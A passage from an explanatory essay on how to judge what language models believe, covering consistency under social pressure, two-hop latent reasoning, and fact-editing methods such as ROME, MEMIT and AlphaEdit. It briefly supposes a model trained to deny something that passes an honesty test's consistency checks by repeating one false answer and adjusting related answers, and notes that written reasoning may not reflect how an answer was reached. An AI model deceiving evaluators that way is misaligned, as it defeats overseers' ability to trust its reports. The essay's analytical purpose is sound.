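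Anyone attributing beliefs to a model should include the direction of the question in the elicitation condition, just as Elga and Rayo include the wording in their access tables. GPT-4's failure to name Pfeiffer's son is poor evidence that it doubted who Cruise's mother was. A confident answer that Cruise was someone else's son would have been better evidence.

### Giving an answer and judging it

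A person can also ask a model for an answer and then, in a fresh conversation, ask whether that answer is correct. The model has to find one name among many the first time, but only has to say yes or no to a given name the second time. People often manage only the second task. Lucille, for example, couldn't recall "Gretl" but recognised it.

Models sometimes fail in the opposite direction, by denying a claim they made in another answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a model in *Illusions of Confidence?* that always named Belfast as the starting point of a railway in Maine, and added that Belfast "is located in Waldo County, Maine". When asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. In another case, the model named "Sexy Boy" as the single from the album *Moon Safari* that featured in a certain film, then denied that the song was on the album.

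A model that gives an answer and then rejects it isn't always incoherent. Suppose it gives "Sexy Boy" a 30% chance of being right and seven other songs 10% each. "Sexy Boy" is its best answer, but "no" is the better reply to "Is it Sexy Boy?" because there is a 70% chance that another song is right. This uncertainty explains the railway case less well, since the model stated the county outright and then denied it. However, the original question mentioned both Belfast and Waldo County, so the model could have assembled its answer from the prompt without storing any link between them. A habit of saying "no" could also produce such denials, so a careful test also changes the answer labels or negates the question. These are selected examples and don't show how common the gap is.

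### Related facts and social pressure

Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, a measure they call self-consistency. All the samples start from the same prompt, so thirty identical answers mainly show that one answer is much more likely than the others after that particular prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its consistent answers when others disagree. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then added a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

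Their alternative, neighbour-consistency belief (NCB), checks whether the model also gets related facts right. For each of 2,000 facts they prepared about eight related questions, which language models and then human experts checked. Some asked about an attribute of the correct answer or something that follows from it, such as whether Belfast is in Waldo County. Others asked the model to pick the right person or thing from a list by a different attribute. If *p*₀ is the share of samples that get the original question right, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for the *m* related questions, the score is:

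NCB = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. If a model always gets the original question right and scores 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on four related ones, its NCB is about 0.55, whereas the ordinary average of the four scores is 0.75.

Xu and colleagues then compared facts with high and low NCB, using only facts with perfect self-consistency, so repeated sampling could not tell the groups apart. When other agents' remarks pointed to a wrong answer, the four models lost 11% to 19% of their accuracy on the 35% of facts with the highest NCB, and 23% to 29% on the 35% with the lowest. They also lost more accuracy on the low-NCB facts when the misleading material came from supposed articles, blogs or social media posts.

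The social effect resembled the one in Solomon Asch's experiments, where people gave plainly wrong answers after hearing a group do so. As the number of wrong agents rose from none to all six, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% on low-NCB facts and from 98% to 81% on high-NCB facts. It helped noticeably if one of the six agents gave the right answer, as a single dissenter did in Asch's studies. These losses are much smaller than the fall to 33.8% in the first test, even though the same model faced unanimous wrong answers in both. The 33.8% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rate of giving in.

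A model that changes its answer under pressure may have revised its belief, as a reasonable person might, since six agents who agree are some evidence. Or it may have kept its view and gone along with the group. Asking the model to reconsider in a second turn usually recovered some accuracy, cutting Qwen3's loss on the low-NCB facts from 28.8% to 16.0%, which suggests the original information was often still available. Reasoning before the first reply was less reliable, and raised Qwen2.5's loss from 25.7% to 31.6%. The wording of the pressure may matter less than the model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) pressed five models that handle images and text on questions they had first answered correctly, and found more variation between models than between paraphrases of the same kind of pressure.

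Size alone doesn't remove the weakness. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the gap between high- and low-NCB facts did not clearly narrow with size. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) also found that larger models were not reliably more consistent as a conversation grew, though further training on code and mathematics helped. They used questions on which every option was acceptable, so that skill at finding the right answer couldn't affect the result.

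The main doubt about NCB is that it may largely measure familiarity. High-scoring facts had a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for low-scoring ones, and they were also easier. The comparison doesn't hold popularity fixed, so a count of how often a fact appears in training might predict resistance nearly as well. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it matters more for the claim that a connected set of beliefs makes the answer stable.

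Agreement across samples of one prompt is therefore weak evidence of belief, and agreement across wordings and related facts is stronger. If the cake model gives 450°F however people ask, rejects 350°F when they suggest it, and answers that a cake needs a hotter oven than a 400°F roast, then a habit of producing "450" after one familiar question can't explain its answers. But developers can train for this kind of agreement. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had got wrong, then trained it to keep its answers the same when other text surrounded the question. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. They acknowledge that the technique could equally entrench false information. A model trained to deny something could likewise pass an honesty test's consistency checks by giving the same false answer to every wording of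 a question and adjusting its answers about related facts to match.

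## Two-hop questions and facts a model knows but does not combine

Agreement across wordings shows that a model reliably gives a fact when asked for it. If the model believes the fact, it should also be able to answer questions that depend on it. The simplest test is a two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer it, the model has to combine the fact that John Lennon performed *Imagine* with the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is called the bridge entity. Models often give both facts correctly but get the two-hop question wrong, and it isn't obvious what this shows about their beliefs.

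In most of the research, the model must answer immediately, so it has to work out the intermediate answer, Lennon, in its activations instead of writing it down. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples where a model gets each step right but the combined question wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions, knows both facts for 80, and gets 50 of those 80 right. The gap is then 30%. Dividing by 80 instead of 100 gives 37.5%, which is a fairer way to compare models that know different numbers of facts.

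*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirmed the gap in models newer than GPT-3, such as Llama 3, and on tasks beyond trivia, such as giving the Spanish for a word's opposite and adding 100 to a number before doubling it.

This measure differs from an ordinary quiz score because it also checks the single facts, and it must check them in the direction the two-hop question uses. Because of the reversal curse, a model that can name the performer of *Imagine* may not be able to list *Imagine* among Lennon's songs. The two-hop question needs only the step from song to performer, so the check should give the song and ask for the performer.

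### Right answers that come from shortcuts

A correct two-hop answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Plenty of text about *Imagine* also mentions Yoko Ono, so a model could learn to associate the song with her directly. It could also guess, since she is one of the best-known spouses of a musician.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, screened for both possibilities by deleting parts of the question. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One was "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". If a model could still produce "Yoko Ono" from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of *Imagine* is", they dropped the question for that model. About 70,000 to 74,000 questions remained, depending on the model. This screen catches lucky guesses and strong associations, but not cases where a model has memorised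 the answer to the full question.

In a 2024 paper, Sohee Yang and colleagues looked inside the model for the missing step. They first tested whether a prompt describing the bridge entity made its name more prominent in the activations than a prompt describing someone else did. They then tested whether increasing that prominence brought the model's two-hop answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named the bridge entity. They found substantial evidence for the first effect but only moderate evidence for the second.

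*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), a follow-up by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, to try to rule out shortcuts. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had read about Johansson and the United States in the same text might answer correctly without working out the year. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. So by 2024 the best models could do latent two-hop reasoning, but their success depended heavily on the kind of fact involved.

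A single model can also use both true two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes work by Anthropic researchers who found both when they traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Shortcuts can make a model look better informed than it is. A model with a direct link from *Imagine* to Ono would keep giving the right answer even if it came to represent Lennon as married to someone else, so its answer would not be evidence of what it believes about the marriage.

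### Invented couples

Researchers can exclude shortcuts by using people who don't exist, because the text from a model's original training can't contain the answer. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. The two facts in a triplet always appeared in separate training examples.

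For 450 of the triplets, the training also included two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both with and without written reasoning. This gave the models a chance to learn to combine such facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could check, gave the right city about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

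The models did better when the two facts had appeared together. When each training document contained both the spouse and the birthplace, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions immediately. It also answered some without any training when the prompt listed the facts among those of ten other couples. But the same-document result may not involve two steps. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a document mentions Russ and then Showing, a model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, without using Hay.

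Their best evidence that a model really takes two steps comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a natural one. For example, they taught Llama that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine the new fact with one from its original training, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time, and it immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. No shortcut could have produced this, since Nadia and Odersky had never appeared together. But 20% is less than a third of what the model could have scored by combining everything it knew.

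These results are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single set-up. Models would appear unable to reason latently if tested only on invented facts, but good at it if tested on famous ones.

### Newer models and filler tokens

Newer models do much better on natural facts. One set of questions from January 2026 chains together facts that are unlikely to appear in the same text, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, the same models scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so any reply that came with reasoning counted as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden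 reasoning went undetected and raised its scores.

Missing facts can't explain the remaining failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the two-hop questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4 on two-hop questions, so it must have failed more than two-thirds of them despite knowing nearly all the facts they needed.

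The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts with filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no useful content. After each question, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 before the model had to answer. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

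This can be consistent with the result in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler can't raise the limit on what a model can do in one pass. Every token still goes through the same number of layers, but filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and later tokens can use the results through attention. A model that doesn't always reach its limit could use this extra computation to get closer to it.

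Filler also makes it harder to say what a model believes. A model can fail to connect two facts and then connect them after a meaningless string of numbers. The numbers have nothing to do with Tesla or the elements, so the model must have had the information already, and the filler only changed whether it could use that information in time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, goes further. In one series of questions, the final step was always to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the person an airport is named after, and the questions differed only in how they identified the city the airport serves:

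| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These questions were hand-picked, with only 20 to 50 attempts each, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the pattern is what we would expect if each extra step made the same facts harder to reach. Astra still believed that Belgrade's airport has a particular name when the question mentioned Einstein.

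Scale alone doesn't guarantee that a model can combine two facts, even when the prompt states both. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of text. In his two-hop test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, pairs each of them with a new person of the same age, and asks when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and most models scored close to that. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design, reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

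The same models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year they otherwise had to find, so they could read the facts but couldn't follow the link between them. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any further training on instructions or reasoning, which may explain why his results are so much worse than those of finished products. Opus 4.5, for example, made no errors on two or three hops when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated the question. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples much earlier in training. A model can therefore fail to combine two facts, even when both are in the prompt, because training hasn't yet taught it how.

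### How the bridge entity travels through the layers

Biran and colleagues traced how models with 7 to 70 billion parameters process two-hop questions phrased as unfinished sentences, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They followed the token "Imagine", where the description of John Lennon ends, and the final "is", where the model must produce its answer.

They used a method called Patchscopes to find out what a vector represents. It copies the vector into a different prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then leaves a space for another item. If the model fills in a description of John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him.

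In the questions that models answered correctly, the computation usually followed this order:

1. In the early layers, the vector for "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the final token.
3. In later layers, the vector for the final token comes to represent Yoko Ono.

In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first became readable around layer 8 on average, and Ono around layer 17. Several methods, including blocking attention between the two tokens, detected the transfer between them in 71% to 97% of cases.

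They also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. Patchscopes could recover the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of those cases, depending on the model. So the model had often identified Lennon but failed to get from him to Ono. The bridge entity also tended to appear later in these failures. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at about layer 12 on average, versus layer 9 when the model answered correctly.

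The researchers suggest that the model runs out of layers that could supply the second fact. A forward pass can't return to earlier layers, so if those layers hold the fact about Lennon's spouse and the model identifies Lennon only after them, it can no longer look the fact up. The researchers tested this with "back-patching", which takes a vector from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer while the model processes the same question again. This lets the layers that may hold the fact use what the model has already worked out.

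Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. The researchers counted a failure as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 combinations, so some corrections may have been luck, and the method isn't usable in practice without knowing which combination to choose. But the inserted vectors came from the model's own processing of the same question and added no new facts, so many of the failures probably occurred because the model computed the information it needed in too late a layer.

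Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if facts were scattered evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so models should get about half of the two-hop questions right. Their models got almost none right. They then forced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on who was married to whom, and only layers 12 to 24 on where the spouses came from. Accuracy without written reasoning still didn't improve. Training the model to represent the bridge entity at the end of its description didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

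One suspected cause of two-hop failures is that the model represents the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in the wrong form for the second lookup. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay comes from, it learns to respond to "Hay" in its input. To say where Russ's spouse comes from, the model must use the result of the first lookup to start the second, but a vector suited to producing a name may not work for this. Written reasoning solves the problem by turning the name into an ordinary input token.

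This might also explain why the Scala questions worked. A model has seen "Scala" in many contexts during its original training, as both a question and an answer, and may have learned a form that works for both. Balesni and colleagues found the success surprising and did not determine its cause.

### Why a fact learned alone can stay out of reach

Whether the form matters is hard to test in a large model, because nobody knows exactly which facts appeared together in its training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, therefore trained a small eight-layer model on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. Each fact linked one entity to another through a relation, as "spouse of" links Ono to Lennon.

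The training data included every fact on its own. It also included two-hop examples that combined 95% of the facts, called practised facts here, with one another. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop example. The model was then tested on new two-hop questions with every mixture of practised and isolated facts. In the question labels, I stands for a practised fact and O for an isolated one.

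| Test | Fact that leads to the bridge entity | Fact that leads from it to the answer | Result with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | Perfect |
| OI | Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training |
| IO | Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

The model gave the isolated facts correctly when asked for them directly. It could also use them to find the bridge entity, but not to get from the bridge entity to the answer, no matter how long training continued.

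To understand the successes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector that the model had for the bridge entity by layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. In the Lennon example, this would be like taking the model's vector for "the author of *In His Own Write*", another description of Lennon, and inserting it into the question about the performer of *Imagine*. If the model represents Lennon the same way in both cases, it should still answer "Yoko Ono".

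Early in training, the swap usually broke the answer, so the model's representation of an entity depended on how the model had reached it. Swaps between practised facts began to work at about the time the model began to pass the II test. Swaps that used isolated facts began to work later, as the model improved on the OI test. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model relied on the vector.

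The failures have a different cause. For a direct question about Lennon's spouse, the lower layers find the answer, and by layer 5 the model has a vector for Ono. The upper layers only have to turn that vector into the word "Ono". In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up his spouse. Training on a fact by itself doesn't teach them to do this. They learn it only from two-hop examples, and only for the facts in those examples.

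Two further experiments support this account. In the first, a linear formula predicted the last layer's vector from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, as one would expect if the upper layers were only translating. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. In the second, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presenting each one as a pair of internal vectors instead of words. The model then did much better on the IO and OO tests, although it had seen no new two-hop examples.

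Running the same layers twice also helped. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, a design they call a looped architecture, so whatever the model learns about looking up a fact on the first run is also available on the second. The vector for a bridge entity became much more like the vector for the same entity as an input. Their cosine similarity rose from −0.003 to 0.81, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and about 0 means that they are unrelated. Accuracy rose to 97% on the IO test and 84% on the OO test. On facts in ordinary language taken from Wikidata, the same design scored 79% and 66%.

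The experiment shows that a model can store a fact, give it on request and still be unable to use it one step later, without having any conflicting belief. This also fits Balesni and colleagues' failed attempt to force facts into the right layers. They controlled which layers learned the birthplaces, but those layers still learned them from questions that named the spouse. However, the experiment used an eight-layer model, which is far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and a large model has probably seen most famous facts in many combinations.

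At least one commercial model may already use looping. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, The Information reported shortly before Astra's release that the model uses looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in Astra and other leading models is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The technical writer Sebastian Raschka treats the details of the architecture as rumour. If the report is right, looping could help explain Astra's success with long chains, since even one extra pass through the early layers gives a model another chance to retrieve facts from them.

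Other changes to training can help. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a model trained to carry its reasoning in extra internal states came close to the two-hop accuracy of written reasoning and took less time. So what a model can work out from the facts it knows depends partly on how its developers built and trained it.

### What a failed answer shows about belief

Suppose a model answers the question about *Imagine* with "Linda Eastman", who married Paul McCartney. The model may lack one of the two facts or have a false belief about who performed the song or whom Lennon married. Or it may have both facts but be unable to combine them before it answers.

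The obvious test is to ask for each fact separately. If the model can't name Lennon's spouse in any wording, it probably lacks the fact. If it consistently names his first wife, Cynthia Powell, it seems to have a different belief or to be answering about a different marriage. If it gives both facts correctly, it seems to have them but fail to access them when answering the two-hop question, especially if it can answer that question when it reasons in writing.

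Wrong answers are also informative, and scoring answers only as right or wrong would discard that information. If a model answered "Cynthia Powell" to both the direct question and the two-hop question, it would have combined its facts successfully, and its answer would be good evidence of what it believes about Lennon's marriage. "Linda Eastman" suggests that the model mistook McCartney for the performer. If the model correctly names the performer when asked, that slip is poor evidence of a belief about either man.

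People have similar limits. Someone may know that a train leaves at 9:47 and takes 85 minutes but be unable to say at once when it arrives. We would still say they believe both facts and need a moment to work out the answer. A model that has to answer immediately doesn't get that moment. On the fragmentation view, answering immediately and writing first are different elicitation conditions, with different information available in each.

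But this excuse has limits. Under the working definition, a belief has to guide what the model says and does, and a fact that appeared only when someone asked for it outright would hardly do that. The facts about the invented couples come close to this when the models must answer immediately. We can still say that the models believed these facts, because they could use them in written reasoning.

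Success with written reasoning, however, is limited evidence of belief. Once the model has written "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon, whose spouse is", it only has to answer what is almost a direct question. Its success shows that it can find and answer the right intermediate question, but not that the fact about Ono guides anything it does without writing. The model may still fail to use that fact when it has to make a quick choice that depends on it.

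The written steps also may not have produced the answer. Balesni and colleagues note that chain of thought doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. A model with a memorised link from *Imagine* to Ono could have selected her name before writing anything about Lennon. This is hardly a concern for the invented couples, because the models were at chance without the written steps and did well with them. For famous facts, a researcher would need to compare a model's answers with and without the written steps, and perhaps alter the written bridge entity to see whether the answer changes with it.

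A model's failure to produce a fact is more revealing when it can write out its reasoning. A shortage of layers no longer explains the failure, so it is more likely that the model lacks the fact, believes something else or has a reason not to report it. The reversal curse could also explain the failure, because a model that writes down "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may still be unable to name her son.

How much a failed immediate answer shows also depends on the model. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures how long a person would take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success without written reasoning. That figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019 and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5. Rough estimates for Astra range from eight minutes to an hour. When GPT-4 missed a two-hop question about well-known facts,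 its limited ability to reason without writing out the steps was usually a good enough explanation. That explanation is less convincing when a model that can follow four or five unwritten steps misses the same question.

Limited reach remains a serious possibility for facts that a model has learned recently. Suppose someone asks the cake model, without letting it reason first, how hot the oven should be for the food that people put candles on at birthdays. The model has to identify the food as cake and then use what it learned about cakes. If its training stated the 450°F figure only in sentences that named cakes, the model may be unable to access the figure at that second step, just as the eight-layer model could not access the isolated facts. It might then give the 350°F it has seen in many birthday recipes. An answer of 350°F would therefore not show that the model was insincere when it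 said 450°F.

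## Edited facts and what fails to change with them

Researchers can change one fact inside a trained model and see what else changes. Suppose they edit a model so that it says the Space Needle is in Paris. If a single belief guides everything the model says about the tower, its answer about which country the tower is in should change too. Often such answers don't change. The edited model then resembles the cake model, because its direct answer conflicts with its other behaviour.

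### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which tended to make the model stop predicting the right answer (here, "Seattle"). Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring one recorded activation at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back.

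Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward networks mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

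Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix *W* in such a network as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the input vector to *W* when the model processes "Needle". Multiplying *W* by *k* gives a value, a vector that carries information about the Space Needle to later layers. To make the model place the tower in Paris, ROME needs a matrix that maps the same key to a new value *v*.

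ROME gets *k* by averaging the keys that "Space Needle" produces after 50 short random texts. It gets *v* by searching for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. ROME then changes the matrix:

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) ÷ [(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*]

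Here *C* summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, which lets ROME pick the update that least disturbs other stored values. When the new matrix multiplies *k*, the term in square brackets cancels and leaves *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. Other keys receive a share of the same change that depends on how much they overlap with *k*. If *C* were the identity matrix and *k* were (1, 0), the key (0.1, 1) would receive a tenth of the change and (0, 1) would receive none.

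After the edit, "The Space Needle is located in the city of" leads to "Paris", and so do most rewordings, because they all contain the name and produce a similar key. But "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" still leads to "the Space Needle", because it contains a different name and produces a different key. Meng and colleagues note that changing both statements takes two edits. The reversal curse therefore applies to edited facts too.

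An edit can still affect more than the sentence it targets. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It continued to place another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the physical sciences. On CounterFact, a large set of false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for nearly 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rewordings.

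### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, changes many facts together and spreads the update over several layers. For each layer it looks for a change Δ to the weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

The first term in MEMIT's objective measures the error on the new facts, whose keys and values are *K*₁ and *V*₁. The second measures the damage to facts the model should keep. Researchers usually estimate this damage from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. MEMIT has to trade one off against the other, and the damage builds up over repeated edits.

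*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the trade-off by restricting which changes the editor can make. It multiplies Δ by a matrix *P*, chosen so that Δ*PK*₀ = 0. The change then has no effect on the layer's output for the sampled keys, since (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀. In practice the sampled keys have some component in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit restricts changes to the directions where that component is very small. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also did less damage to facts about similar subjects.

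Neither method works out what else the new fact implies. Both also try to preserve the sampled facts, even when the edit gives a reason to change them. If the sample included the Space Needle's country, AlphaEdit would try to keep the model's old answer.

### The founding benchmarks

In 2023, two groups published tests of whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. In one, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters are in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

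The main set has 9,218 such questions, of which Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 in their experiments. A smaller set of 1,868 uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall one at a time. They gave each question in three wordings and counted one correct answer as success. These are GPT-J's results on the main set:

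| | Edited facts recalled | Questions for which it recalled every fact | Multi-hop questions correct | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fall from 40.5% to about 7% probably overstates the effect of editing. Some of the original chains could have had shortcuts, whereas nothing in GPT-J's training linked WALL-E to Beijing. GPT-J was also poor at combining facts before it was edited. But it recalled more of the edited facts after MEMIT than after ROME and still did worse with written reasoning, so answering the direct question correctly was a poor guide to whether the model could use the new fact.

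Zhong and colleagues' remedy, MeLLo, doesn't change the model's weights. It keeps the edits in a separate list, has the model split a question into steps, and checks each intermediate answer against the list. Simon and Ewetz, in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), add a check that the steps fit together, so that a step that needs a person doesn't receive a place. Their system was 22.8% more accurate on average than similar ones. With these systems, the updated belief, if there is one, belongs to the model and the list together, because the model would go back to its old answer without the list.

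Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random false ones and 1,000 false ones about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. It uses six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

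| Criterion | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The new sibling also appears when a question uses Prince's full name, Prince Rogers Nelson |
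| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only related questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged 38% to 66% across the criteria, depending on the model and the set of facts. The models almost always handled aliases well but did worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for those about popular subjects, perhaps because a model has more related facts to update about a famous person.

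Edited models usually fail these questions for reasons other than still holding the old belief. Cohen and colleagues found this by reading 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and editing method. In its failures, LLaMA edited with ROME gave the old answer 20.5% of the time, avoided answering 45% of the time, with phrases like "a mystery", and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text the other 34.5%. Most of the failures therefore show that the edit disrupted the model's other answers without making them fit the new fact.

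Later methods still score poorly on parts of RippleEdits. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases, 48% on Compositionality I, 21% on logical generalization and 0% on Compositionality II. MEMIT and SUIT, a newer editor, also scored 0% on Compositionality II. The way these methods work suggests that they fail because a phrase like "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain Prince's name, so it may never produce the key that the editor changed, at least not in a layer where the change would help.

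*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) combines the two compositionality criteria in RippleEdits into a single reasoning score, which would hide this pattern. Comparisons between methods also need care, because each method's score covers only its own successful edits. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits succeeded, depending on the set-up.

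### Getting the old fact back

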